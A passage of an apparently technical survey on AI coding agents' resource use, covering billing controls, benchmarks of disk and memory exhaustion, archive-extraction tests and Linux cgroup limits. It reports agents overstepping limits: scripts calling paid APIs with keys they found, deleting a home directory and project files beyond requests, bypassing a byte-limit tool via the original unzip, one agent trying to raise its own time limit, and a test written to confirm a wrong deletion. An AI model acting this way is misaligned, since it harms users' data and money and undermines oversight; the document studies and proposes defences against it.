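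The order affects which remedy would have worked. If the session still had some of its allowance, it may have chosen a script as the efficient way to process more than a thousand items, and stopping work at the subscription limit would have come too late. A rule against paid calls would have covered both possibilities, and dev112 now includes one in every task. But that rule works only if the model follows it, whereas keeping the key where the agent cannot read it doesn't depend on the model's behavior. Codex's default sandbox turns off network access and would also have blocked the calls, so this session was probably running with fewer restrictions.

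### Top-ups, research runs and intended spending

In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Reed Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes leaving Codex to revive an old project on a home computer while travelling in Europe. The agent got into a loop and reviewed the same data over and over. OpenAI charged $5 each time the prepaid credit ran out, sometimes more than 20 times a day, until the total was just under $500. Albergotti had never set a limit on these automatic top-ups.

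Codex's later explanation, that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally", is weak evidence of the cause because a model's account of an earlier session may be only a plausible guess. The cause of the billing failure is clearer. Each charge was small enough to ignore, and the only person who could have stopped the charges had a poor internet connection and wasn't checking.

A coding agent can also start more agents than the user expects without being stuck in a loop. The newsletter Build to Launch describes a case in which a user asked Claude to research tool servers and Claude Code started 101 agents, 75 of them to check facts. Together, the agents made 723 searches and page reads in 13 minutes. The user had not asked for so many agents and stopped the research. Claude had chosen a built-in research workflow that is designed to work this way. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows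 in Claude Code* warns that such workflows can use substantially more tokens than a typical session.

In *I burned all my tokens researching how to save tokens*, Bartosz Kotrys describes building a research system that used up the whole limit of a Claude Max 5x subscription in 30 minutes. Kotrys had meant to run many agents, but not to reach the limit that quickly.

The size of a bill does not show whether the spending was a mistake. OpenAI's researchers use around $600 worth of tokens a day, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, so an ordinary day for one of them costs more than dev112's incident. Some use more than $7,000 a day. Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw assistant, used $1.3 million worth of tokens in a month on a project meant to explore software development without budget constraints. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator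 burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that a faster, more expensive mode accounted for about $1 million of this.

The term "runaway" better fits spending that nobody chose to pay for, or that continues after the work has stopped being useful. Albergotti's loop meets both conditions, but dev112's scripts meet only the first, because they appear to have been doing the assigned analysis. Uber is harder to classify because managers wanted the usage but apparently hadn't planned for the total. ITPro reports that the company encouraged staff to use AI heavily, spent its annual AI budget in four months, and then introduced caps for individual users.

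### Which controls stop the spending

Some controls reject requests at the limit, and others only send a message.

| Control | What happens at the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spend alert | Someone gets a message; requests continue | Nobody may read it in time |
| Monthly hard limit | The provider rejects requests | One bad day can use the whole month's budget |
| Prepaid balance | The provider rejects requests | Automatic top-ups refill it |
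| Cap on concurrent sub-agents | No more can run at the same time | New ones can start as others finish |
| Token budget for a task | The harness stops the work | It misses calls made by the agent's scripts |

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which let traffic continue, from hard limits, which make API requests fail with an error. Spending can slightly exceed a hard limit before the block takes effect. Users have to turn on enforcement with a separate switch after entering the monthly amount.

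OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the hard limits to 22 July, three days after dev112's incident. In May 2024, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted OpenAI's settings page as stating that requests above an earlier version of the project cap would be rejected. Later wording, which a user quotes in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, described a soft threshold above which requests continued. Someone who entered $600 understandably expected the spending to stop there.

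A monthly limit sized for a production application is too high to contain one afternoon of runaway spending. Even an enforced $600 limit would have done little in dev112's case. The rest of July's spending came to about $359. If all of it had come before the incident, the scripts could still have spent about $240 of the $453 before reaching the limit. If it had all come afterwards, the limit would not have stopped the scripts at all.

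A limit on requests or tokens per minute helps with bursts, and OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend* recommends using one alongside alerts. With a limit of 100,000 uncached input tokens a minute, for instance, an agent using GPT-6.2 Sol could spend at most $12 an hour on input.

A prepaid balance is also an enforced limit as long as automatic top-ups are off. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists a specific error for an account with no credit left and notes that retrying will not restore access. The cut-off may be late, though, as one user in the forum thread *How to set organization usage limits?* warned that a balance can go negative for hours before requests stop.

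Caps on sub-agents limit how fast an agent can spend, but not its total spending. Codex has a setting for how many sub-agents can be open at once, but an agent capped at two can still start hundreds overnight. Claude Code can limit the number of turns a custom sub-agent takes, but Aident's *Claude Code Subagents Burning Tokens?* points out that this does not limit how many sub-agents the main agent starts.

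A budget for the whole task addresses that gap. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one that OpenAI added to test versions of Codex 0.147. All agents on a task share one token budget. Codex gives reminders as the budget runs down and stops the work when it runs out. Previously, Codex did not add up the requests made by separate sub-agents. The shared budget would help with a polling loop or a research run with too many agents, but it would not have counted the requests from dev112's scripts, which bypassed Codex.

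Only a control on the key or at the provider covers those requests. Vercel, a cloud company, offers one through its gateway, which passes requests on to model providers. *AI Gateway now supports team and project spend budgets* (Philemon, McKenney and Zheng, 2026) describes dollar limits for a key, a project or a team. The gateway blocks further requests once a limit is reached. An agent that finds a key issued by a model provider can still bypass the gateway by calling that provider directly.

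A developer whose agent needs paid access can give it a separate OpenAI project with its own key and a hard limit, such as $20. If the agent overspends, its requests fail while the production application keeps running. The agent should not be able to read the application's keys or any key for another provider, since dev112's scripts could switch between two providers. An administrator's key is even riskier, because OpenAI's *Spend Limit* describes a single API request that deletes an organisation's hard limit.

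## Tests of whether agents avoid filling memory and disk

A few tests from 2025 and 2026 give many agents the same input and record what each one does, to find out whether agents take precautions such as checking a file's size without being told to. These tests are needed because people report agents that fill their disks but rarely post about agents that take such precautions. The tests cover disk space better than memory.

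### Requests for heavy computation

In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) tested code interpreters, services in which a model writes a program and runs it on the provider's servers. Chua gave seven models from OpenAI and Google the CIRCLE benchmark's 1,260 prompts, which call for a lot of processor time, memory or disk space.

Sixty of the prompts are direct requests, such as one to encode and decode a block of random numbers repeatedly for 90 to 150 seconds. The other 1,200 combine 60 more requests with 20 cover stories, such as a user who needs a heavy load to tune a system that adds servers automatically. GPT-4.1 sorted the responses into six categories. The table shows three, and the other three were offers of a safer alternative, requests for clarification, and code that did not do the whole task.

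| Model | Refused | Ran the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

The Gemini models timed out more often partly because Google stopped their programs after 30 seconds.

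The low refusal rates are less alarming than they look because Chua kept the prompts within the interpreters' limits, including a memory cap of one to two gigabytes, so a completed task did no damage. It isn't obvious that a model should refuse a two-minute calculation that the user asked for and the provider's limits allow.

The refusal rates give little support to Chua's further conclusion that the cover stories weaken the models' defences. o4-mini, which refused most often, turned down 7.4% of the prompts with a cover story and at most one of the 60 without. The timeout rates Chua compares, 29.3% with a cover story and 6.7% without, match the figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone.

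GPT-4.1 was both the judge and one of the models it judged. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed CIRCLE and twelve similar prompt sets. None of the thirteen came with a standard statistic for how well judges agree on what counts as a refusal. Young and Moody also warn against comparing refusal rates between sets, because the sets measure different things. All seven models Chua tested are more than a year old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

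### Ordinary coding tasks

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for resource exhaustion in routine work, such as writing functions, moving files and running tests. It tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three open-source agents, each with three other models. Another model read the log of each run and flagged excessive resource use.

It flagged between 0% and 35% of runs, depending on the agent, the model and the kind of task. Claude Code's rate was 0% for writing functions, 1.5% for managing files and 19% for running or testing code. When GPT-5 wrote functions, the rate varied widely by harness, from 1% in smolagents to 4.8% in OpenHands and 35% in Agno, which often reran files after intermediate edits.

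These rates don't show how often a machine was in danger, because the label covers infinite loops and very large files but also agents that keep repeating a failed command, which may use hardly any memory or disk space. In a sample of 200 runs, the judging model agreed with human annotators 93.5% of the time. That is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because if people flagged one run in ten, a judge that never flagged anything would still agree with them on 90% of runs.

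Do and colleagues added rules to the prompt about reading the relevant files and staying within the task, but this made little difference to resource exhaustion. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 6.9% to 7.8% in smolagents and fell from 14.4% to 12.6% in OpenHands. The researchers' own remedy, which gives the agent narrower tools for each task, halved the average rate of misbehaviour in smolagents but did not reduce resource exhaustion there. Neither experiment tested an explicit instruction to limit memory or disk use.

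### An archive of unknown size

A developer may give an agent the path of a ZIP archive, a single file that holds many others in compressed form. A common way to inspect its contents is to extract it, which writes all the files to disk. *Step-Zero Attack* (Qin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this first step "Step Zero" because it can affect the machine before the model has read any of the contents.

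Their November 2026 study combined seven harnesses with six models, for 42 pairs. The harnesses were Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Qwen Code, mini-SWE-agent, gptme and smolagents. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and four from Chinese companies: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The whole prompt was a path such as `./project.zip`, and the harnesses approved every tool call automatically.

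The archive contained 169 files with a total listed size of 3,896 bytes. One file was much larger than its listed size, so extracting everything wrote about 8 MiB (8.4 million bytes). The researchers had set a disk budget of 4 MiB but did not tell the agents about it. Each pair also received a harmless version of the archive, which had the same file names and listed sizes, but its listed sizes were accurate.

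A monitor checked the disk every 20 milliseconds, and a proxy recorded everything the harness sent to the model. Together, these records showed whether disk use went over budget before the model had seen the contents of any file.

The agents exceeded the budget in 32 of the 42 pairs, and in 26 of these before any file's contents had reached the model. A safeguard that inspects what the model reads would have acted too late in those 26. The agents never exceeded the budget with the twin, although they extracted it in 37 pairs, so the oversized file caused the overruns.

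In 17 of the 32 overruns, the agent had listed the archive first and received the false sizes. All 33 runs that extracted the archive used the standard `unzip` program, and none set a limit on how much the program could write. In the one extraction that stayed within the budget, Gemini 4 Argon examined the archive's internal records and skipped the oversized file.

Some models exceeded the budget far more often than others. Qin and colleagues ran the archive test three times, and the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models exceeded the budget in all 84 of their runs. Gemini 4 Argon extracted the archive in 8 of its 21 runs and GPT-6 Sol in 7. When these two stayed within the budget, they usually read files from the archive without writing them to disk.

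A capable model can therefore avoid the problem without instructions, but neither model did so reliably. Gemini's care may also have been limited to archives. When Qin and colleagues tested downloads and images whose contents did not match their file names, Gemini 4 Argon saved the wrong contents more often than any other model.

The wording of the request also affected whether agents exceeded the budget. Qin and colleagues tested more specific tasks on 28 pairs involving the four models that always went over budget. When they asked only for a value from a configuration file, the agent found it in every pair and exceeded the budget in just two. When they asked the agent to extract the project and run its tests, it exceeded the budget in all 28. A developer who says what the archive is for may prevent an unnecessary extraction, but many tasks require one.

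### Counting bytes during extraction

Refusing to extract an archive when its listed sizes add up to too much is an unreliable precaution, because whoever made the archive can list any size and some extraction programs keep writing past it. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, warns Python programmers about this check for the same reason. In a coding rule, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University recommends counting the bytes during extraction instead.

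Qin and colleagues built an extraction tool on this principle:

1. It decompresses a small piece of a file in memory and adds the length to a running total.
2. If the piece would take the total over the limit, the tool stops before writing it.
3. Otherwise, it writes the piece to a private folder.
4. It moves the files into the project only if all of them fit within the limit.

A false label makes no difference because the tool never relies on it. If the tool refuses an archive, it leaves the project folder unchanged.

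The researchers first compared ways of limiting archive extraction without using a model. They tried each of ten problem archives five times. The largest archive expanded to 512 MiB.

| Method | Runs within 4 MiB | Most written in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain `unzip` | 0 of 50 | 512 MiB |
| Check of the declared sizes | 30 of 50 | 512 MiB |
| 4 MiB cap on each file | 0 of 50 | Just over 4 MiB |
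| Watchdog that stops `unzip` at 4 MiB | 0 of 50 | 4.5 MiB |
| Byte-counting tool | 50 of 50 | 4 MiB |

The per-file cap and the watchdog that stood in for a disk quota both scored zero, but they let usage go only slightly over the limit and would have protected a real disk. However, they stop the work partway through and leave damaged or missing files, and a later step could mistake the result for the complete project.

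The researchers then gave agents the byte-counting tool, again with four models and seven harnesses. Offering it as an optional addition to the normal shell did not help. Agents used it in 5 of 28 runs, but they also ran an ordinary extraction program in all 28 and exceeded the budget every time. When the researchers installed the tool in place of `unzip`, agents exceeded the budget in none of 28 runs, compared with 28 of 28 without it.

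This result was partly luck. After the tool refused the archive, 15 of the 28 agents tried to extract it another way, nearly always with Python's built-in ZIP library. They stayed within the budget only because that library stops at the archive's listed size, which was far too low. The researchers then applied the byte limit to the Python library as well and used an archive whose false size was harder to detect. One of the 28 runs still exceeded the budget, because the agent called the original `unzip` by its full path. A check of declared sizes failed in all 28 runs. The limit is therefore safer inside the harness's own tools or in the operating system, where the agent can't bypass it.

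The tool did not measurably reduce task completion. Agents asked to extract the project and run its tests succeeded in 25 of 28 runs with the tool and 23 of 28 without it. With so few runs, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 14 percentage points to a gain of 29. The tool increased extraction time from 6 to 58 milliseconds, a negligible difference compared with the time a single model query takes.

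The agents could finish the job within the budget, so the tests presumably did not need the oversized file. In a project that did need it, the tool would have blocked legitimate work until someone raised the limit. A limit of 4 MiB would also reject many ordinary archives, and Qin and colleagues leave the choice of limit to whoever deploys the tool. The tool counts each extraction separately, so an agent could still fill a disk with many small ones.

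### How serious the overruns were

Writing 8 MiB would not harm a real machine. A laptop with 100 GB free could hold almost 12,000 copies of the extracted archive. Nobody had told the agents that space was limited, and a developer with the same archive would probably have run `unzip` too.

Qin and colleagues also made an archive that correctly declared its size of 8 MiB, and all 28 pairs still exceeded the budget with it. Twelve had read a listing that showed the true size, and it was reasonable to go ahead for only 8 MiB. The figure of 32 of 42 therefore measures how often agents open an unknown archive with no limit in place in case it turns out to be huge, not how often they endanger a computer.

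The results with larger archives are more worrying. With a 64 MiB file, agents exceeded the budget in 27 of 28 runs and typically wrote the whole file. With a 512 MiB file, they exceeded it in all seven runs, and one wrote a gigabyte. The harnesses' default timeouts did not stop any of these runs. One agent also filled 2,481 MiB of disk space by repeatedly extracting an archive that contained an 8 MiB file.

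Even these amounts fit on most disks. Qin and colleagues found that agents often fail to take a precaution, but they did not report a disk filling up. They also did not measure memory use, and none of the six models they tested was a Claude model. A more direct test would give agents an archive that accurately states its extracted size, make that size larger than the free disk space, and record whether the agents compare the two numbers before extracting it.

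*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a small case in which a limit was reached. A tester who was not the agent's owner asked it by email to remember all their conversations, and the agent kept a file that grew with every message. The tester also sent attachments of about 10 MB, and after ten emails the mail server stopped working. The agent had not told its owner about the growing storage. This is better evidence of a missing warning than of heavy disk use, because the server failed after only about 100 MB of attachments.

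### Leftover files and a deleted home directory

Disks also fill up with leftover files. In the tests by Do and colleagues, Claude Code left behind unrequested files in 79% of the tasks that involved running or testing code. A few scripts take up almost no space, but downloads, build files and copies of projects can add up to gigabytes.

In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of agents leaving gigabytes of data in `/tmp`, the shared folder for temporary files on Linux. He asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and delete it afterwards (Guillemot, 2026, *Bad news*).

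It was hard to tell when a file was no longer needed. An agent might stay open in a terminal for a week, and deleting its files during that time could break its work. Red Hat, a company that makes a version of Linux, advises against removing files from `/tmp` unless you know that nothing is using them. Fable wrote a script to detect active agents, but Guillemot found it too complicated. Fable then started a critical review of its own design, which Guillemot had not requested. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the harness switched to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

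Opus 4.8 noticed that a careless script could follow a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) in `/tmp` and delete data elsewhere. The model wrote a deletion script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`, and tested it by trying to delete Guillemot's home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. The script deleted the home directory but left the junk in `/tmp`.

Guillemot's posts say only that the protection did not work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the script correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but the test's cleanup step used the same variable name as the test, and that variable still pointed to the home directory. If this is right, the safeguard worked and the cleanup step caused the deletion.

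Guillemot stopped the process too late to save the 700 GB of data. There was no daily backup, but most of the data could be pieced together from online copies, session logs and other fragments. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model probably contributed. That is possible, but nobody has shown that Fable would have avoided the mistake, and programmers make similar mistakes when they reuse variables.

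The test was dangerous whichever model wrote it, because any mistake would destroy real files. A folder of dummy files would have tested the same rule. Running the test in a container without access to the home directory would have protected Guillemot's data even from a badly written cleanup step.

An agent's own test can also pass when the agent has deleted the wrong code. In *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code, a Kimi model deleted an interface that the program still needed. It then wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone. The test passed, but one of the project's existing test files failed.

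In other cleanups, agents deleted more than the user wanted. In a simulated case in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a user who was short of storage asked for a list of old files to consider removing, and the agent deleted the files without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In another, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

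Deletions made up 39% of the 207 reports that described actual harm or a working attack. The harm was at least partly permanent in 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered. People are more likely to report disasters than successful cleanups, so these figures cannot show how often cleanup fails.

The researchers propose a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user approves them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. Deleted files stay on the disk until the user approves the deletion, which is a drawback for someone trying to free up space.

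Guillemot's original idea of a separate temporary folder for each agent was sound. The harness can create the folder when a session starts and delete it once the session and all its processes have ended, so nobody has to guess which files in a shared folder are still in use. A size limit on the folder would keep leftover files from filling the disk even if the cleanup never ran, as a storage cap would have kept The AI Scientist from saving a terabyte of checkpoints.

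## Measured resource use and the trouble with fixed memory limits

The archive tests did not cover memory, but Zheng and colleagues had measured it in February 2026 for *AgentCgroup*. They found that an agent uses little memory most of the time but briefly needs many times as much, which makes it hard to choose a fixed limit.

### Memory use, second by second

Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from real open-source projects. They ran 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, for 144 runs in total. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, on a machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. They recorded memory and processor use every second.

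Early in a run, a container used about 185 MB, mostly for the harness. Looking through files added 4.5 MB on average, and Git commands added 13.5 MB. Test runs used much more memory, and the largest 5% of their spikes exceeded 518 MB with Haiku and 234 MB with GLM.

The bursts typically lasted one or two seconds. Memory use changed by as much as 2.9 GB between consecutive samples, so sampling once a second probably missed some of the true peaks. With Haiku, 98.5% of the bursts above 300 MB happened during tool calls, compared with only 67.3% with GLM. Background processes left over from earlier commands might explain some of the bursts outside tool calls.

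One task, on the medical imaging library pydicom, peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4. Zheng and colleagues compare this with ratios between about 1 and 3 for other kinds of cloud software. That exaggerates the contrast, because it sets the most extreme agent task against typical values for everything else. The variation between tasks is more useful for choosing a limit. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB, a 20-fold difference, and was almost uncorrelated with the number of exchanges with the model (the correlation was below 0.11).

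Repeated test runs, which occurred in 85% of the Haiku tasks and 97% of the GLM tasks, make a fixed memory limit even harder to choose. Memory could build up by as much as 502 MB over these runs, so a limit that is high enough for the first run may be too low for the fifth.

The agents used little processor time, averaging 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, so a machine that runs many agents will usually run out of memory first.

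### Two settings, two ways to fail

Linux offers two main ways to limit a cgroup's memory. One is `memory.max`, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes as a hard limit. When the group reaches it, the kernel first tries to free some of the group's memory. If that fails, the out-of-memory killer ends a process inside the group without touching programs outside it.

The other setting, `memory.high`, never triggers a kill. When a group goes over it, the kernel slows the group's processes and makes them give up memory, for example by dropping file data that they can read again from disk. Usage can still rise above this limit in extreme conditions. The Linux kernel documentation recommends the setting when a separate program watches the group and either grants it more memory or ends the work.

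Both settings are off by default. An operator who turns one on has to pick a number, and the pydicom task shows why that is difficult. Suppose a company wants to run many such agents on a machine with 128 GB. If it reserves enough for the peak, it can run

128 GB ÷ 4 GB = 32 agents

On average, these use about 8 GB between them, so roughly 94% of the memory sits idle. If the company reserves only the average, it can on paper run

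131,072 MB ÷ 264 MB ≈ 496 agents

The harness takes about 185 MB of each 264 MB share, which leaves 79 MB for commands. That is enough for Git but not for a substantial test run. If `memory.max` is 264 MB, the kernel kills the first such run when it reaches the limit. If `memory.high` is 264 MB instead, the run continues but may become extremely slow.

### Sharing the idle memory

The company could also let the agents share the memory, in the hope that they don't all need it at once. To estimate how far this can go with a simple model, suppose each agent uses 185 MB 98% of the time and 4,060 MB the other 2%, which gives almost the same average as the pydicom task.

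| Agents | Simultaneous peaks that fit in 128 GB | Average number at peak |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 29 | 2 |
| 300 | 19 | 6 |
| 496 | 10 | 10 |

With 100 agents, memory would almost never run out. With 496, it would be short about 40% of the time.

The model assumes that the peaks are independent, but they often aren't, because agents that start similar tasks at the same time tend to reach their test runs around the same time.

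*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to train and test agents, in which very large numbers of sandboxes share machines. About 90% of the sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, and they often request more memory than they need. A single machine has run at least 3,200 containers. With that many containers, a machine with the average memory of about 1.6 TB would have less than 500 MB for each, whereas a sample request in the paper asks for 4,096 MB. Each machine checks its remaining capacity before it accepts another sandbox and refuses if there is too little.

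### How often a fixed limit kills

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) directly measures the harm a tight limit does. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting guaranteed each container exactly the resources the benchmark recommends for the task, and the system killed the container as soon as it used more.

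| Setting | Tasks with infrastructure errors |
|---|---|
| Kill at the recommended amount | 5.8% |
| Kill at three times that amount | 2.1% |
| No cap | 0.5% |

Tripling the limit removed nearly two-thirds of the errors but had no clear effect on the success rate, because most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised success by almost four more percentage points. Agents could then install large libraries and run heavy test suites that the lower limits had prevented.

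So a fixed limit is less destructive than the pydicom example suggests, if it is set well above a sensible estimate of the memory the task needs. Terminal-Bench supplies such an estimate for every task, but a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug has none. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount of memory and the kill threshold separately, so that a brief spike does not end a run.

### What a kill destroys

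When the kernel kills a web server, the harm is usually small, because the server keeps its important data in a database and another copy can take over within seconds. A coding agent may have spent half an hour reading files, trying fixes and learning which ones fail. According to Zheng and colleagues, the running process holds all of this context in memory, so the context is lost if the kernel kills the process.

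A restart is also slow. Starting the container and the harness took 31% to 48% of total task time in their measurements. The new run may then take a different approach and reach a different solution, or fail to find one.

How much the agent loses depends on which process the kernel kills. If it kills `pytest`, the harness keeps running and the model receives an error it can respond to. But the kernel scores each process separately. Suppose a container has a limit of 1 GB, the harness holds 185 MB, and twenty test workers hold 50 MB each. The workers caused the shortage, but the harness is the largest single process, so the kernel kills the harness and the conversation is lost.

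Zheng and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that nobody can save or move this context. TenonAgent, a later system for running many agents on one machine, keeps the conversation in a separate program outside the sandbox and saves the agent's files before shutting the sandbox down. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, found that this was safe after 93.4% of the agents' actions on one benchmark and all of them on another. The exceptions are cases where something must stay running, such as a web server that the next command needs. A harness that saves its conversation as it goes therefore loses much less in a kill.

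### A limit for each tool call

Zheng and colleagues propose to limit each tool call separately instead of setting one number for the whole container. Their prototype, also called AgentCgroup, works as follows:

1. The agent can attach a hint to a command, such as `memory:high` for a test suite or `memory:low` for reading a file.
2. A small wrapper around the shell intercepts the command and creates a new cgroup for it inside the agent's own cgroup. The wrapper translates the hint into a `memory.high` value for the new group.
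3. The command runs. If it uses too much memory, small programs loaded into the kernel slow it down, and then freeze it if necessary. They react within microseconds, whereas an ordinary monitoring program needs tens of milliseconds.
4. If the command dies or cannot continue, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to its error output, with the peak memory use and a suggestion to attempt less at once. The agent can then choose a lighter method, such as running one test file at a time.
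5. When the command ends, the wrapper records its peak memory and removes the group.

The harness stays outside the command's group, so a limit on `pytest` doesn't apply to the program that holds the conversation. The wrapper requires no changes to the harness.

The fourth step relies on the agent having a lighter method to choose. Anthropic describes one such case, a Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a full set of data-science libraries and run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A clear message could plausibly move a model from the first approach to the second, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

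In a small evaluation, the researchers replayed three recorded memory traces, one high-priority and two low-priority, at 50 times normal speed on a laptop-class machine with 16 GB of memory. Together the traces needed about 1,233 MB, but the researchers limited them to 1,100 MB. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority one took only 2.8% longer. In a second test with a 1,300 MB limit, the slowest 5% of the high-priority trace's memory requests became 29% faster.

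This shows that slowing a process down can save it from being killed. It does not show whether the hints or the feedback work, because a recording cannot declare what it needs or change its approach after an error. The prototype also requires a patched version of Linux.

### Two later tests of AgentCgroup

In November 2026, two other groups built their own versions of AgentCgroup to compare with new systems. In both comparisons, it did badly.

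Zhang and colleagues ran batches of agent tasks on a virtual machine with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. On a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, their version of AgentCgroup avoided out-of-memory crashes but took 293.4 minutes. The same batch took 43.4 minutes with no memory control, including the time spent repeating tasks that crashed, and 7.9 minutes with TenonAgent.

The delay came from `memory.high`. The researchers classified tasks as heavy or light in advance and gave each light task a threshold of 400 MB. Whenever a light task needed more than that, for example to load a dataset, the kernel kept taking memory away from it. Swap was off, so the kernel could presumably free memory only by dropping file data and program code, which the task then had to read from disk again. A higher threshold let too many tasks grow at once, and the crashes returned.

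This is strong evidence against a fixed `memory.high` threshold but weaker evidence against AgentCgroup, which is supposed to set a new threshold for each command. However, the 400 MB figure matches the one Zheng and colleagues used for low-priority work in their evaluation.

The second comparison concerns a different harm, inaccurate timing. An agent that tries to make a program faster has to time it, and the timing is wrong if other agents are using the processor or memory. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures tool-call fidelity, its term for the share of tool calls that take at most 10% longer than the slowest of five runs with fully reserved resources. It excludes calls shorter than a second.

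TideSand is their system for running many agents on one machine without distorting such timings. It sits between the harness and the model provider. When the model's reply contains a demanding tool call, TideSand holds the reply back until the machine has room, and to the harness this looks like a slow model. It uses the peaks of the agent's last three demanding calls to estimate how much processor time the new call will need. When memory runs short, it moves to disk the memory of agents waiting for a model, and brings it back before their next call.

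The TideSand evaluation used three benchmarks and two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It replayed recorded sessions but actually ran the tool calls. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a system that reserved each agent's full allowance, with similar fidelity. The version of AgentCgroup built for the comparison had a fidelity of 52% to 84%, which was 9% to 42% lower than TideSand's, and its throughput was within 11% of a simple policy that admits agents until the machine is full.

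Poor fidelity can change an agent's results. The researchers took finished solutions to AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up numerical programs, and scored the same solutions under different policies. Compared with full reservation, simply overfilling the machine changed the scores by 77% on average, with enormous variation between tasks. TideSand changed them by 4%, close to the 1% change from repeating the fully reserved run.

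When an agent is fixing a bug, a test that takes 30% longer is only a nuisance unless it hits a timeout. Fidelity matters most when the agent is measuring speed, as in automated research.

The version of AgentCgroup in this comparison also differed from the original. It could not create a separate group for each command, so it applied the limits to the whole sandbox. A fixed rule chose the hint from the type of command. When a command had been slowed for 30 seconds, the software raised the hint to imitate an agent's reaction. No model declared its own needs or responded to feedback in either comparison, so the most distinctive part of AgentCgroup remains untested.

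### Whether the agent should have a say

Zheng and colleagues let the agent influence its own limit because they think past use is a poor predictor of what the agent will do next. An average over earlier commands does not show whether the next command will run one test or the whole suite, but the model has that information.

TideSand relies on measurements and does not use anything the agent might declare. TenonAgent feeds text from the prompt and the command, along with the memory use of earlier steps, to a separate statistical model. That model identified 82.9% of the actions that went on to use more than 1 GB, and 77.3% of its warnings were correct. Memory use is therefore more predictable than Zheng and colleagues suggest, but a system like this still needs some protection against the roughly one in six heavy actions it misses.

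Relying on the agent to say how much memory a command needs is risky. The model may be wrong, as it probably would have been about the runaway `ugrep` search. The agent may also learn that `memory:high` makes its commands run faster and attach it to every command. The AI Scientist responded to a time limit by trying to raise it, and a hint that directly controls the memory limit would allow an agent to raise its own limit.

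Huang and colleagues treat everything their agents run as untrustworthy, partly because of accidents. One agent ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line forever, and the system saved tens of gigabytes of the output. Even so, DeepSeek lets agents manage resources within limits. An agent can divide its quota among smaller projects but cannot hand out more than it has.

Linux cgroups work in the same way. Whatever happens inside a group, nothing in it can exceed the limits of the group above. An operator can therefore accept hints from the agent and still enforce a ceiling that takes no account of them. On the 128 GB machine, the settings for one agent might be:

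| Group | Limit | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent runs, including the harness | `memory.max` = 5 GB | Operator |
| All tool calls together | `memory.max` = 4.5 GB | Operator |
| A single tool call | `memory.high` = 256 MB, 1 GB or 4 GB | Agent's hint |

The harness needs its own group alongside those for the tool calls, because the kernel does not let a group that directly contains processes divide memory among smaller groups.

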